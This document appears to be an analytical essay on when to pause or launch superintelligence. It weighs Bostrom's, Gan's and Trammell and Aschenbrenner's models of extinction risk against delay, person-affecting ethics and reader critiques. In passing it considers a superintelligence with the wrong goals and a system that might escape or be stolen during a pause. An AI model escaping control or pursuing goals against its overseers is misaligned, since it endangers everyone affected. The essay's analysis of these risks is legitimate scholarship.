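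Gan builds a more detailed version for the period in which AI takes over AI research. He measures danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month, and adds it up over time. A month's pause has a net value of mA − w, where m is the fraction by which a month of safety research lowers later hazards, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current AI running. He starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that going at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. On these assumptions, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.117 from a total hazard of 1.386. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the AI already running is dangerous and there is little later hazard left for safety research to reduce.

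In the same scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. By Bostrom's exchange rate, that reduction would be worth far more than a year's delay. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, and Gan fitted that number, m, to the forecasters' judgments. If the research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure to risk.

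### Growing out of danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that people who worry about extinction should usually want faster technological progress. In its simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced our technology is. Technology passes through each level once on its way up, so the total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, which lowers the total if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed.

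On this model, stopping technological progress is the worst option, because even a tiny yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to a near certainty if it continues long enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower, but we would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

They also explain why the risk might fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future becomes more worth protecting, so they spend a larger share of what they have on safety. Even if every new technology in itself makes the world more dangerous, the yearly risk can rise and then fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of the argument,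 in which growth raises the yearly risk but reduces the number of dangerous years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent today that peaks in about 25 years. In their example, humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the pattern easy to see, so this is not a forecast. At Bostrom's exchange rate, the extra safety is worth about 11 million years of delay, while arriving ten years sooner is worth only ten. Even in this example, almost all the benefit of hurrying comes from the reduced risk.

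The forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes Aschenbrenner's slogan that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". One commenter doubted that this would hold if the risk peaked high enough. In the simplest model it still holds, because a high peak makes it even more important not to linger there. The doubt is more reasonable if we could stop well before the peak, at a very low yearly risk. A civilization that stopped at a risk of one in a million a year would last a million years on average, which is long enough for most purposes. But a total utilitarian would probably prefer even a 10 percent chance of getting past the peak and lasting a billion years.

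A greater weakness of the simplest model is that it assumes everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if dangerous technology can be sped up while protective policies and tools improve at their own pace, speeding up the technology can lower the chance of long-run survival from well above zero to exactly zero. They find better results when a planner adjusts safety spending optimally as technology changes, but they acknowledge that real policy may fall far short of this.

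Their results are also mixed for transition risk. If each invention carries the same risk whether people introduce it alone or alongside others, speed has no effect on the total risk. If introducing several at once adds danger, going faster raises the total. If it reduces the danger, perhaps because one monitoring system can cover several experiments, going faster lowers the total. Good policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps, though this partly reflects the model's assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at no extra cost. The newest version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk. Beyond it, faster growth still increases consumption but also increases risk.

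Gan's case for an early pause is compatible with this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study speeding up technology in general, whereas Gan studies one technology that people could hold back while they work on making it safe. The main question they leave open is how we gain safety knowledge. Slowing down helps if we learn to control a technology by working on it for longer, but it can leave us in danger for longer if we learn mostly by building better technology or by becoming rich enough to pay for protection.

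### What "Minimize existential risk!" takes for granted

Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians can simplify their goal of maximizing expected wellbeing to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" This simplification works well only if "risk" means the total over all time. For example, banning a dangerous technology could lower the risk for the next decade but raise the total, if the technology would have removed other dangers.

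The maxim also requires a long future, which means that the yearly risk must eventually become tiny and any discount rate must fall close to zero. It requires the value of civilization to level off, or at least to grow much more slowly than exponentially. And it assumes that all the futures in which we succeed are about equally good. If some were twice as good as others, making the better ones more likely could matter as much as survival.

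Finally, T has to include the lives of people who may never exist. Someone who counts only people alive today has perhaps forty years of life per person to protect, unless those people can live long enough to share in the settled future. Ten years of delay is then no longer negligible. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 paper about existing people, finds that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

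## What follows if only existing people count?

When a government decides how much to spend on safer roads, it counts the people whose lives the roads will save but ignores their future descendants, who together will probably enjoy far more wellbeing than the survivors. Frick's dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), takes this example from the philosopher John Broome. Its title echoes Jan Narveson's slogan that we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. Broome argued against this neutrality for almost fifteen years and admitted that he still found it appealing. Anyone who accepts it can deny that Bostrom's trillions of unlived lives are a loss.

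There is also an argument for neutrality, which Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, traces to Narveson. It starts from the person-affecting idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. A child who never exists is not worse off for it, so adding a happy person does not make the world better if everyone else is equally well off either way.

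### Which future people are left?

In the last part of his 2003 paper, Bostrom considers a utilitarian whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now and people who will come to exist. In a footnote, he excludes nearly all future people from this group. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any action that significantly affects the future also changes who meets whom and when they conceive. Hardly any future person would therefore be better or worse off under another option, as in Parfit's example of the country that used up its resources. Bostrom makes an exception only for fetuses and fertilized eggs.

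Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and he saw it as a difficulty for person-affecting views. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a moderately happy child, or wait and have a different child who will be very happy. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to wait, yet she makes nobody worse off if she doesn't. Without trying to solve the problem, Bostrom accepts the person-affecting view for the sake of argument and asks what it implies for the people it still counts, who are roughly the people alive today.

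### If nobody alive now reaches the stars

If no one alive today will live long enough to use much of the energy and matter in space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in all. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. His person-affecting utilitarian should therefore treat existential risk as very important, but whether she should work on it depends on where she can do the most good. For a total utilitarian, delaying the settlement of space by less than a ten-thousandth of a second would lose as much, by Bostrom's lower estimate, which assumes biological people.

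Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a first attempt at the calculation that Bostrom left open. There were by then 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would cost 32.5 years each and 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, which is one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that a billion dollars would cut a year's risk by a hundredth of itself. On his model, the billion dollars saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, at a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life and a range from $1,500 to $26,000. (Dividing a billion dollars by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The mean is higher presumably because Lewis's inputs are ranges, and the cases in which the money achieves little pull the average cost up.)

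At that price, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than the best global health programs but more cost-effective than extra healthcare spending in rich countries. The result depends mostly on guesses about how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. If the risk were 10 percent a century and a billion dollars still removed a hundredth of it, a year of life would cost about $900. Lewis thinks his numbers are on the cautious side. He adds that someone who counts only people alive today should care most about risks in the near future, because many of those people will have died of other causes by later decades.

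### If somebody does

Lewis mostly leaves out the possibility that some survivors go on to live extremely long and happy lives. Bostrom thinks it could matter more than everything else. If a technological singularity comes within our lifetimes, or researchers learn to halt and reverse ageing, some people alive now could live to see humanity settle space. He argues that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should be confident enough to put the chance below 1 percent. That record is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it is also a reason to doubt the technologists who expected these breakthroughs within decades, and it does not favor 1 percent over 0.1 percent.

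The exact probability matters less than the size of the prize. A 1 percent chance of the prize is worth more than 40 ordinary years only if the prize itself is worth more than 4,000. Bostrom imagines a person living for perhaps billions of subjective years with greatly expanded mental powers. If each of those years were only as good as one of ours, a 1 percent chance of a billion of them would be worth ten million ordinary years, far more than 40.

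Vast resources may not do a person that much good. Bostrom's example is Bill Gates, who does not seem to be dramatically better off than many people with far less money. Once someone's basic needs are met, each further dollar adds less. Bostrom replies that future technology may offer new ways of turning resources into wellbeing, above all by lengthening life and enlarging the mind, and that it is "by no means clear" that these benefits must diminish sharply. He has a point about length of life, because a second good century would probably be worth about as much to the person living it as the first. But a person-affecting view counts these benefits only if they go to someone alive today, and it is harder to say whether a mind that had grown and changed for a million years would still be that person.

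If the benefit does level off, the result depends on its maximum. Suppose the best life anyone could have is worth 1,000 ordinary years. A 1 percent chance of such a life adds ten years to the 40 that extinction would take from each person anyway, so existential risk is again one great problem among several. If the maximum is a million years, the same chance adds 10,000, and preventing extinction would do far more for people now alive than anything else we could do.

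### Why speed counts again

A total utilitarian does not mind who lives in the settled galaxies as long as somebody does, but a person-affecting utilitarian wants the benefits to reach people who exist now, some of whom die every day. Bostrom therefore gives her two equally important goals: avoiding catastrophe, and keeping present people alive until they can benefit. If a safer path is also slower, she has to weigh the lower risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone against the higher risk that present people die of old age first.

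About 150,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.9 percent of a population of six billion each year. If only existing people count, and each person who dies loses a chance at the same enormous prize, a year's delay lowers the value of the future by roughly 0.9 percent, just as a 0.9 percent discount rate would. Raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent is then worth a delay of about 1.4 years, compared with 12.3 million years for a total utilitarian. As the people alive today age, more of them die each year, so the same gain in safety justifies an even shorter delay. Bostrom's 2026 models cover this trade-off in far more detail.

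The person-affecting utilitarian wants speed mainly in medicine, though. If doctors could stop people from ageing, far fewer would die each year, and she could accept a much longer wait for everything else. She might then be nearly as patient about settling space as a total utilitarian is.

### Can we really be neutral?

Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives object to creating miserable ones. If a couple know that any child they have will suffer so badly that its life is not worth living, they have a strong reason not to have it. Philosophers call this view the procreation asymmetry, which holds that there is a moral reason not to create a miserable life but no moral reason to create a happy life just because it would be happy.

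The argument for neutrality does not deliver this. As Beckstead points out, if nonexistence cannot be worse for a happy child, it cannot be better for a wretched one either, so creating the wretched child would make nothing worse. Bostrom's footnote has the same problem. He writes that on the person-affecting view, effects on which people will exist give us no general moral reason to act, and this would cover people who will suffer terribly. (He says elsewhere in the paper that his version of the view may not be the best one.)

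Neutrality also has trouble with the woman who can wait to conceive. If adding a moderately happy child and adding a very happy child are each exactly as good as adding nobody, then the two additions are equally good, and she has no reason to wait.

Frick tries to keep the asymmetry and still explain why she should wait. He compares creating people to making promises. I have a reason not to make a promise I can't keep, but no reason to make promises just because I could keep them. Frick thinks our reasons to benefit people work the same way, because they depend on there being someone to benefit. On his view, if I create a person, I must ensure that their life is worth living. I can meet this requirement by creating someone happy or by creating nobody, so it gives me no reason to have a happy child. If the child would be miserable whatever I did, I can meet it only by not having the child.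 Frick adds that if I am going to create somebody, I have a reason to choose the possible child whose life would go better.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticize this account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* but find it more plausible than earlier ones. The comparison with promises is imperfect, because keeping a promise to you may leave you no better off than if I had never made it, whereas Frick agrees that a happy life is good for the person who lives it. A total utilitarian can reply that this is the reason to create that person. Frick does not claim to have an argument that would change the total utilitarian's mind.

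### What neutrality implies about extinction

Beckstead's main objections concern the end of humanity. In one example, nearly everyone in the future has an excellent life, but a very small number of people have a painful disease that makes their lives not worth living. If the bad lives count and the good ones don't, as a strict version of the asymmetry holds, it would be better if nobody existed. A similar problem arises when a mother can give her child either a life that is certain to be neutral or a 99.99 percent chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01 percent chance of one not worth living. On the strict view she should choose the neutral life, because the gamble has a downside and no upside.

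Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, distinguishes reasons that require us to act from reasons that only justify acting. Perhaps the happiness of future people can never require us to create them, but can justify creating them even though a few others will have bad lives. In that case, it is permissible either to let humanity continue or to let it end. This seems a fair reply to the case of the few bad lives, but many people will find it hard to accept that preventing extinction is optional.

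Thomas also develops a fuller theory, in which people who will exist either way count in full. If two futures contain different people, he matches them up by number and compares how well they live. Any surplus people in the larger future count only if their lives are bad. Preventing extinction then matters only for the sake of people who already exist, since all the happy people who would come later are surplus. But if humanity is going to settle a supercluster anyway, making its inhabitants slightly happier could outweigh anything we might do for one another today. Much of what is at stake in Bostrom's argument therefore still matters under this theory, as a question of how well future people live. Thomas expects a wide range of views to support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, which suffering-focused views make the main priority.

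A more moderate position gives possible people some weight, but less than existing people. Beckstead grants that this fits some of our judgments. Most of us would rather restore the sight of ten blind people than pay couples to have ten extra children, even though the children would have sight and everything else in life. But a small discount hardly changes such choices, and a large one brings back the earlier problem. Suppose happy future lives count for 5 percent of their value and miserable ones count in full. If 95 percent of people have lives worth 100 and the rest have lives worth −100, the weighted average is 4.75 − 5 = −0.25, so extinction would be better.

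A moderate discount on possible people's happiness does little to weaken Bostrom's argument either. If their happiness counted for only a billionth of an existing person's, each second of delay would still lose the equivalent of 30,000 lives, even on his biological estimate. To escape the argument this way, someone has to give happy possible people no weight or almost none.

Neutrality about adding people is hard to accept in another of Beckstead's cases, where everyone freely decides not to have children, everyone alive is a little better off as a result, and humanity dies out. Many people think this would be a terrible loss. Frick agrees, but thinks this is compatible with neutrality. We try to save endangered languages and cultures because they are valuable in themselves, and we don't conclude that they should have as many speakers or members as possible. He argues that humanity is valuable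 in the same way, so each generation has a reason to help it survive. This reason supports safety but does not grow with the number of people, so a few billion people on Earth would satisfy it as well as a supercluster full of them. On this view, unused starlight is no loss, and the main reason to settle other star systems is that it might help humanity last longer.

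## How much AI risk could existing people accept for longer lives?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to the person-affecting view and asks when people should launch superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He argues that these people should often accept a high risk of extinction, because most of them will otherwise die within a few decades and a superintelligence that worked as intended could keep them alive for much longer.

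Bostrom is arguing against people who want to stop AI development, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He answers that if nobody builds it, everyone still dies, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day. Yudkowsky himself cited daily deaths as a reason to hurry in 2000, and three years later Bostrom explained why a total utilitarian should care more about safety than speed.

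Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. The patient could also wait for a more skillful surgeon, but might die waiting. Bostrom builds a series of models of this choice, leaving out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds.

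### Launch now or never

The simplest model compares how long people alive today would live, on average, with and without superintelligence. Without it, they have about 40 years left, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. Superintelligence might let medicine keep everyone at the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is roughly 0.07 percent a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Bostrom calls this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

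Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability x. It raises expected remaining life if

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97 percent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If it also made each year twice as good, that limit would rise to 67 percent, and the limit for the much longer lifespan would rise to 98.6 percent. In the paper's PDF, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible", which seems the better word.

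The calculation assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life. If only one person in ten did, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77 percent. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several LessWrong readers worried that a few powerful people might control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than dying. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could accept a higher risk of building one than the calculation allows.

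### How long to wait

People can also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p₀ the risk of catastrophe if people launched today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If they launch after t years, their expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

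The first term is the time they can expect to live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it works, times the 1/m₁ years they would then have left.

To find the best date, consider waiting a moment longer when the risk has fallen to P. People lose (1 − P)/m₁ expected years if they die in that moment, which happens at rate m₀. In return they live through the moment itself, and the launch becomes safer at rate rP, which is worth rP/m₁ years. The two sides balance when m₀(1 − P)/m₁ = 1 + rP/m₁, so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

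P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent each year, which makes r about 0.105. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1400, P is about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes 9.4 years to reach that level. Launching immediately would give people 700 more years on average. Waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910, even though a fifth of them would die during the wait in the model. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2 percent, but more than half of them would be dead by then, and the average would fall to about 670.

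| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

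These are Bostrom's results with one correction. He prints a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, but a LessWrong reader noticed that his formula gives 31.4. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Fast progress soon makes the risk low enough, and waiting achieves little if there is almost no progress.

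The formula closely resembles the earlier rule for humanity as a whole, in which waiting exposes everyone to a background risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) had already warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles. With Bostrom's starting AI risk of 20 percent, falling by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait about 30 years if the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. Existing people should accept more risk and wait only eight months, because they die at 2.5 percent a year in his model.

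Some LessWrong readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it mainly to illustrate a point. Raising it to a million years would shorten the 9.4-year wait only to 9.1 years, because people who expect a larger gain also have more reason to make sure they get it. A much smaller gain would change the wait more, lengthening it to almost 20 years if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

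The death rate before launch is a more serious problem. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifetime, but it implies more than 500,000 deaths a day at the start, about three times the number Bostrom cites. Most people die old, so the real rate today is only about 0.8 percent a year. If it stayed there, the best wait under the formula would be about 20 years at a 50 percent risk, and 11 years instead of eight months at a 20 percent risk. The rate will rise as the people now alive get older, so the best waits are probably somewhat shorter, but still longer than the simple model gives.

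### What changes the date

Bostrom then adds other features of people's interests one at a time. In the table below, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Model | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
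| Moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people wait longer because most of the years they could gain are in the distant future, while the years they risk losing are close. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, so the highest risk people should accept in the launch-or-never model falls from 97 to 44 percent.

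Discounting the future more heavily can lengthen the wait before launch, but it can shorten the wait if life after launch would be much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner. For people facing a 50 percent risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is equally good before and after launch. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

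The better life after launch would be, the earlier people would choose to launch, but only up to a point. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, people facing a 50 percent risk would still wait about three and a half years, since waiting would improve their chance of living to enjoy it.

People may also value each extra year less when they already expect many. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics, in which a life twice as long is about 1.67 times as good. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining life, and Bostrom thinks most people would refuse it. But that person would accept if winning made their remaining life 2.6 times as long. I doubt that most people would, so the model may still understate how cautious people are.

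People's interests also differ widely from the average. At a 50 percent risk, the simple formula implies that someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. People who are poor or unhappy have less to lose. Many ethicists think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, because the old and the sick would have the most urgent claims.

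Bostrom considers the opposing view that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. An early launch would then put the young at risk for the sake of extra years that hardly matter. He replies that old age looks unattractive mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people value further years. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

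Medicine could change the launch date far more than any of this. If doctors could lower the death rate to m₁ without superintelligence, P in the simple formula would be zero, and people would have no reason to launch while any risk remained. Even expecting such a breakthrough would be a reason to wait. Bostrom imagines learning that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a smaller risk of dying first than they now face over ten years.

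One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This criticism is fair, since a good chance of a breakthrough could justify waiting for it. Bostrom agreed that existing people would do best to wait longer if there were better anti-ageing medicine or better cryonics, which preserves the dead in the hope of reviving them. But he noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

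### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a model in which safety research varies in speed. Before anyone has built an AI capable enough to become superintelligent, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Once they have such a system, they can test it directly, watch how it behaves as they slowly increase its abilities, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

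In Bostrom's examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then at 25 percent a year for another year. Together these two periods cut the risk almost in half, and a pause is most valuable during them. The risk then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that. Suppose the system is five years away, today's risk is 50 percent, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until the system arrives. In that case, Bostrom finds that people should pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, then launch it at a risk of about 15 percent.

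If people could also choose how soon the system arrives, many of them should want it earlier. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. With a starting risk of 20 percent in the same example, the best plan is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which would lower the risk at launch to about 10 percent. If they let the five years pass and then paused for the best length of time, 3.6 months, the risk would be about 8 percent, but they would launch four years later.

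Many of the best pauses in his results last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes one kind of progress gives way to a slower kind. The lengths therefore mostly reflect his guesses about the burst. It seems plausible that a month of research may be worth more once the real system exists, but this assumes that researchers can safely keep and study a system they do not yet trust.

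Gan's model instead favors pausing early, partly because a late pause leaves dangerous AI running. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once such a system exists, for example through new bioweapons or a war between great powers. Doubling the death rate from then on shortens his pauses, in most cases only modestly. But a doubled death rate is a mild version of the danger. If the system might escape or be stolen during the pause, building it quickly could be the most dangerous part of his plan.

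Bostrom also models what people should do if they don't know how risky the system is. He supposes that the risk when the system first exists could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and that researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time, so the tests can identify very risky systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In his model, people should launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This changes the average launch time from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one of his scenarios and from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

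### How a pause could go wrong

Nobody controls the launch date, though Bostrom's analysis so far has assumed that people can choose it. He lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If governments paused too early, people might conclude that pausing was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security could shift research to the military, which would probably be less open about it. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ended. Enforcing a pause might require powerful institutions that push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause meant to be brief might also never end, and then nobody would get the benefits of superintelligence.

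Bostrom is least worried about a pause by a single leading company, because the pause would end once its rivals caught up. A government moratorium could last too long, particularly if it came from a broad political movement against AI. A worldwide ban with strict inspections would prevent some cheating but would also be the most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue elsewhere.

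These dangers are real, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is. They also don't all count against pausing in the same way, since several of them, as one LessWrong reader pointed out, come from pauses that fail to stop development. A failed pause could still leave the world worse off than no attempt, but to show this, someone would have to compare its dangers with those of continuing to race. Bostrom also acknowledges that a campaign for a pause might do some good even if it failed, for example by attracting money for safety research.

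Many of his best pauses are also in tension with his own advice. They last a year or more, but he writes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead. A company acting alone would lose its lead during such a pause, so the pause would need the kind of government action or international agreement that he considers more dangerous. He does suggest a limited version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.

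### Would existing people accept the gamble?

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected share of people who die. One LessWrong reader thought this undermined the whole argument. In the launch-or-never model, killing 97 percent of humanity for certain and giving the remaining 3 percent lives of 1,400 years is exactly as good as taking a 97 percent risk of killing everyone for a 3 percent chance of long lives for all. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the killing could have children. Parfit made the same point about his two wars.

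Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out other things that matter, including how the benefits are distributed. He added that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to outcomes in which a few live for centuries while the rest die. These distinctions are reasonable, but they don't follow from adding up years of life, so anyone who relies on them accepts that the total does not settle what we should do. The reader also noted that the problem remains when the model allows for waiting. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the model's best launch date still leaves a 32 percent risk of killing everyone.

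The same reader tested what happens if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19 to about 6 percent. Every wait in Bostrom's first set of results grew by at least four years, including the cases where he would launch at once. The waits grow this much because life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, so a long extra wait reduces it fairly little. I think this is the most important weakness in the case for haste, because it requires only a mild concern for future generations that many people probably have.

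Bostrom discusses people's concern for others only where those others are already alive. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, so he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that people also want other things, such as for the world not to end or to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed, but thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He also thought AI might help people understand the world by giving them better explanations.

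How much people care about the survival of humanity is partly an empirical question. Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they value all possible future people equally. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That result counts against the idea that most people are total utilitarians, but it does not show that they are indifferent to extinction. Even the weak concern in the reader's test delayed the launch by years.

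The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks. In *Full speed ahead!*, he expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and thinks such paternalism is indefensible when it involves a large risk of killing everyone. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

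Kulveit similarly objected to the comparison with surgery, since a patient decides whether to have the operation, while a planner seems to decide for everyone in Bostrom's models. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the risks can inform a decision without settling who should make it. This is a fair defense of the calculations, but if people differ as much as the model implies, with some wanting to launch within months and others wanting to wait more than a decade, no date suits everyone and the question of who decides becomes harder to postpone.

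### The half that came first

Häggström was also angry about the order in which Bostrom published his work. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to study this moral view now and postponing the impersonal one to a future that may never come, even if Bostrom can say he was only exploring one view. Bostrom had planned to include the impersonal analysis but dropped it to keep the paper from growing even longer, adding that it "might never get done".

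On LessWrong, Bostrom defended his choice to use a person-affecting view by pointing out that his earlier papers, including *Astronomical Waste*, had mostly worked out the impersonal view. He does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may deserve a vote in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure about ethics gives several theories a say. Philosophers routinely work out what different theories imply, and he is right that his critics rarely object when he does this for total utilitarianism.

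The earlier papers do not specify when to launch superintelligence, but a rough answer is easy to calculate. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, a total utilitarian should wait about 38 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, existing people should wait 9.4 years. Readers who see only the second number could easily mistake it for advice to humanity as a whole, particularly since Bostrom sometimes omits the qualification that it counts only existing people. In his conclusion, for example, he calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this is true only if we ignore future generations.

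An early LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, introduced Bostrom's paper as mainly a study of the best way to pause, whereas Häggström, another early reader, read it as mostly a case for rushing ahead. Both readings have some basis, since Bostrom recommends a pause and, in many of his scenarios, moving faster until then. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would still quote it as a general argument for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström particularly feared that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to press on without asking anyone else.

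## How did the argument shape longtermist priorities?

Early readers of *Astronomical Waste* tended to remember its advice about safety but not its case for speed. In June 2007, for example, the investor behind the Bayesian Investor Blog summarized Bostrom's paper as an argument that philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing the extinction of intelligent life. The summary did not mention the losses from delay.

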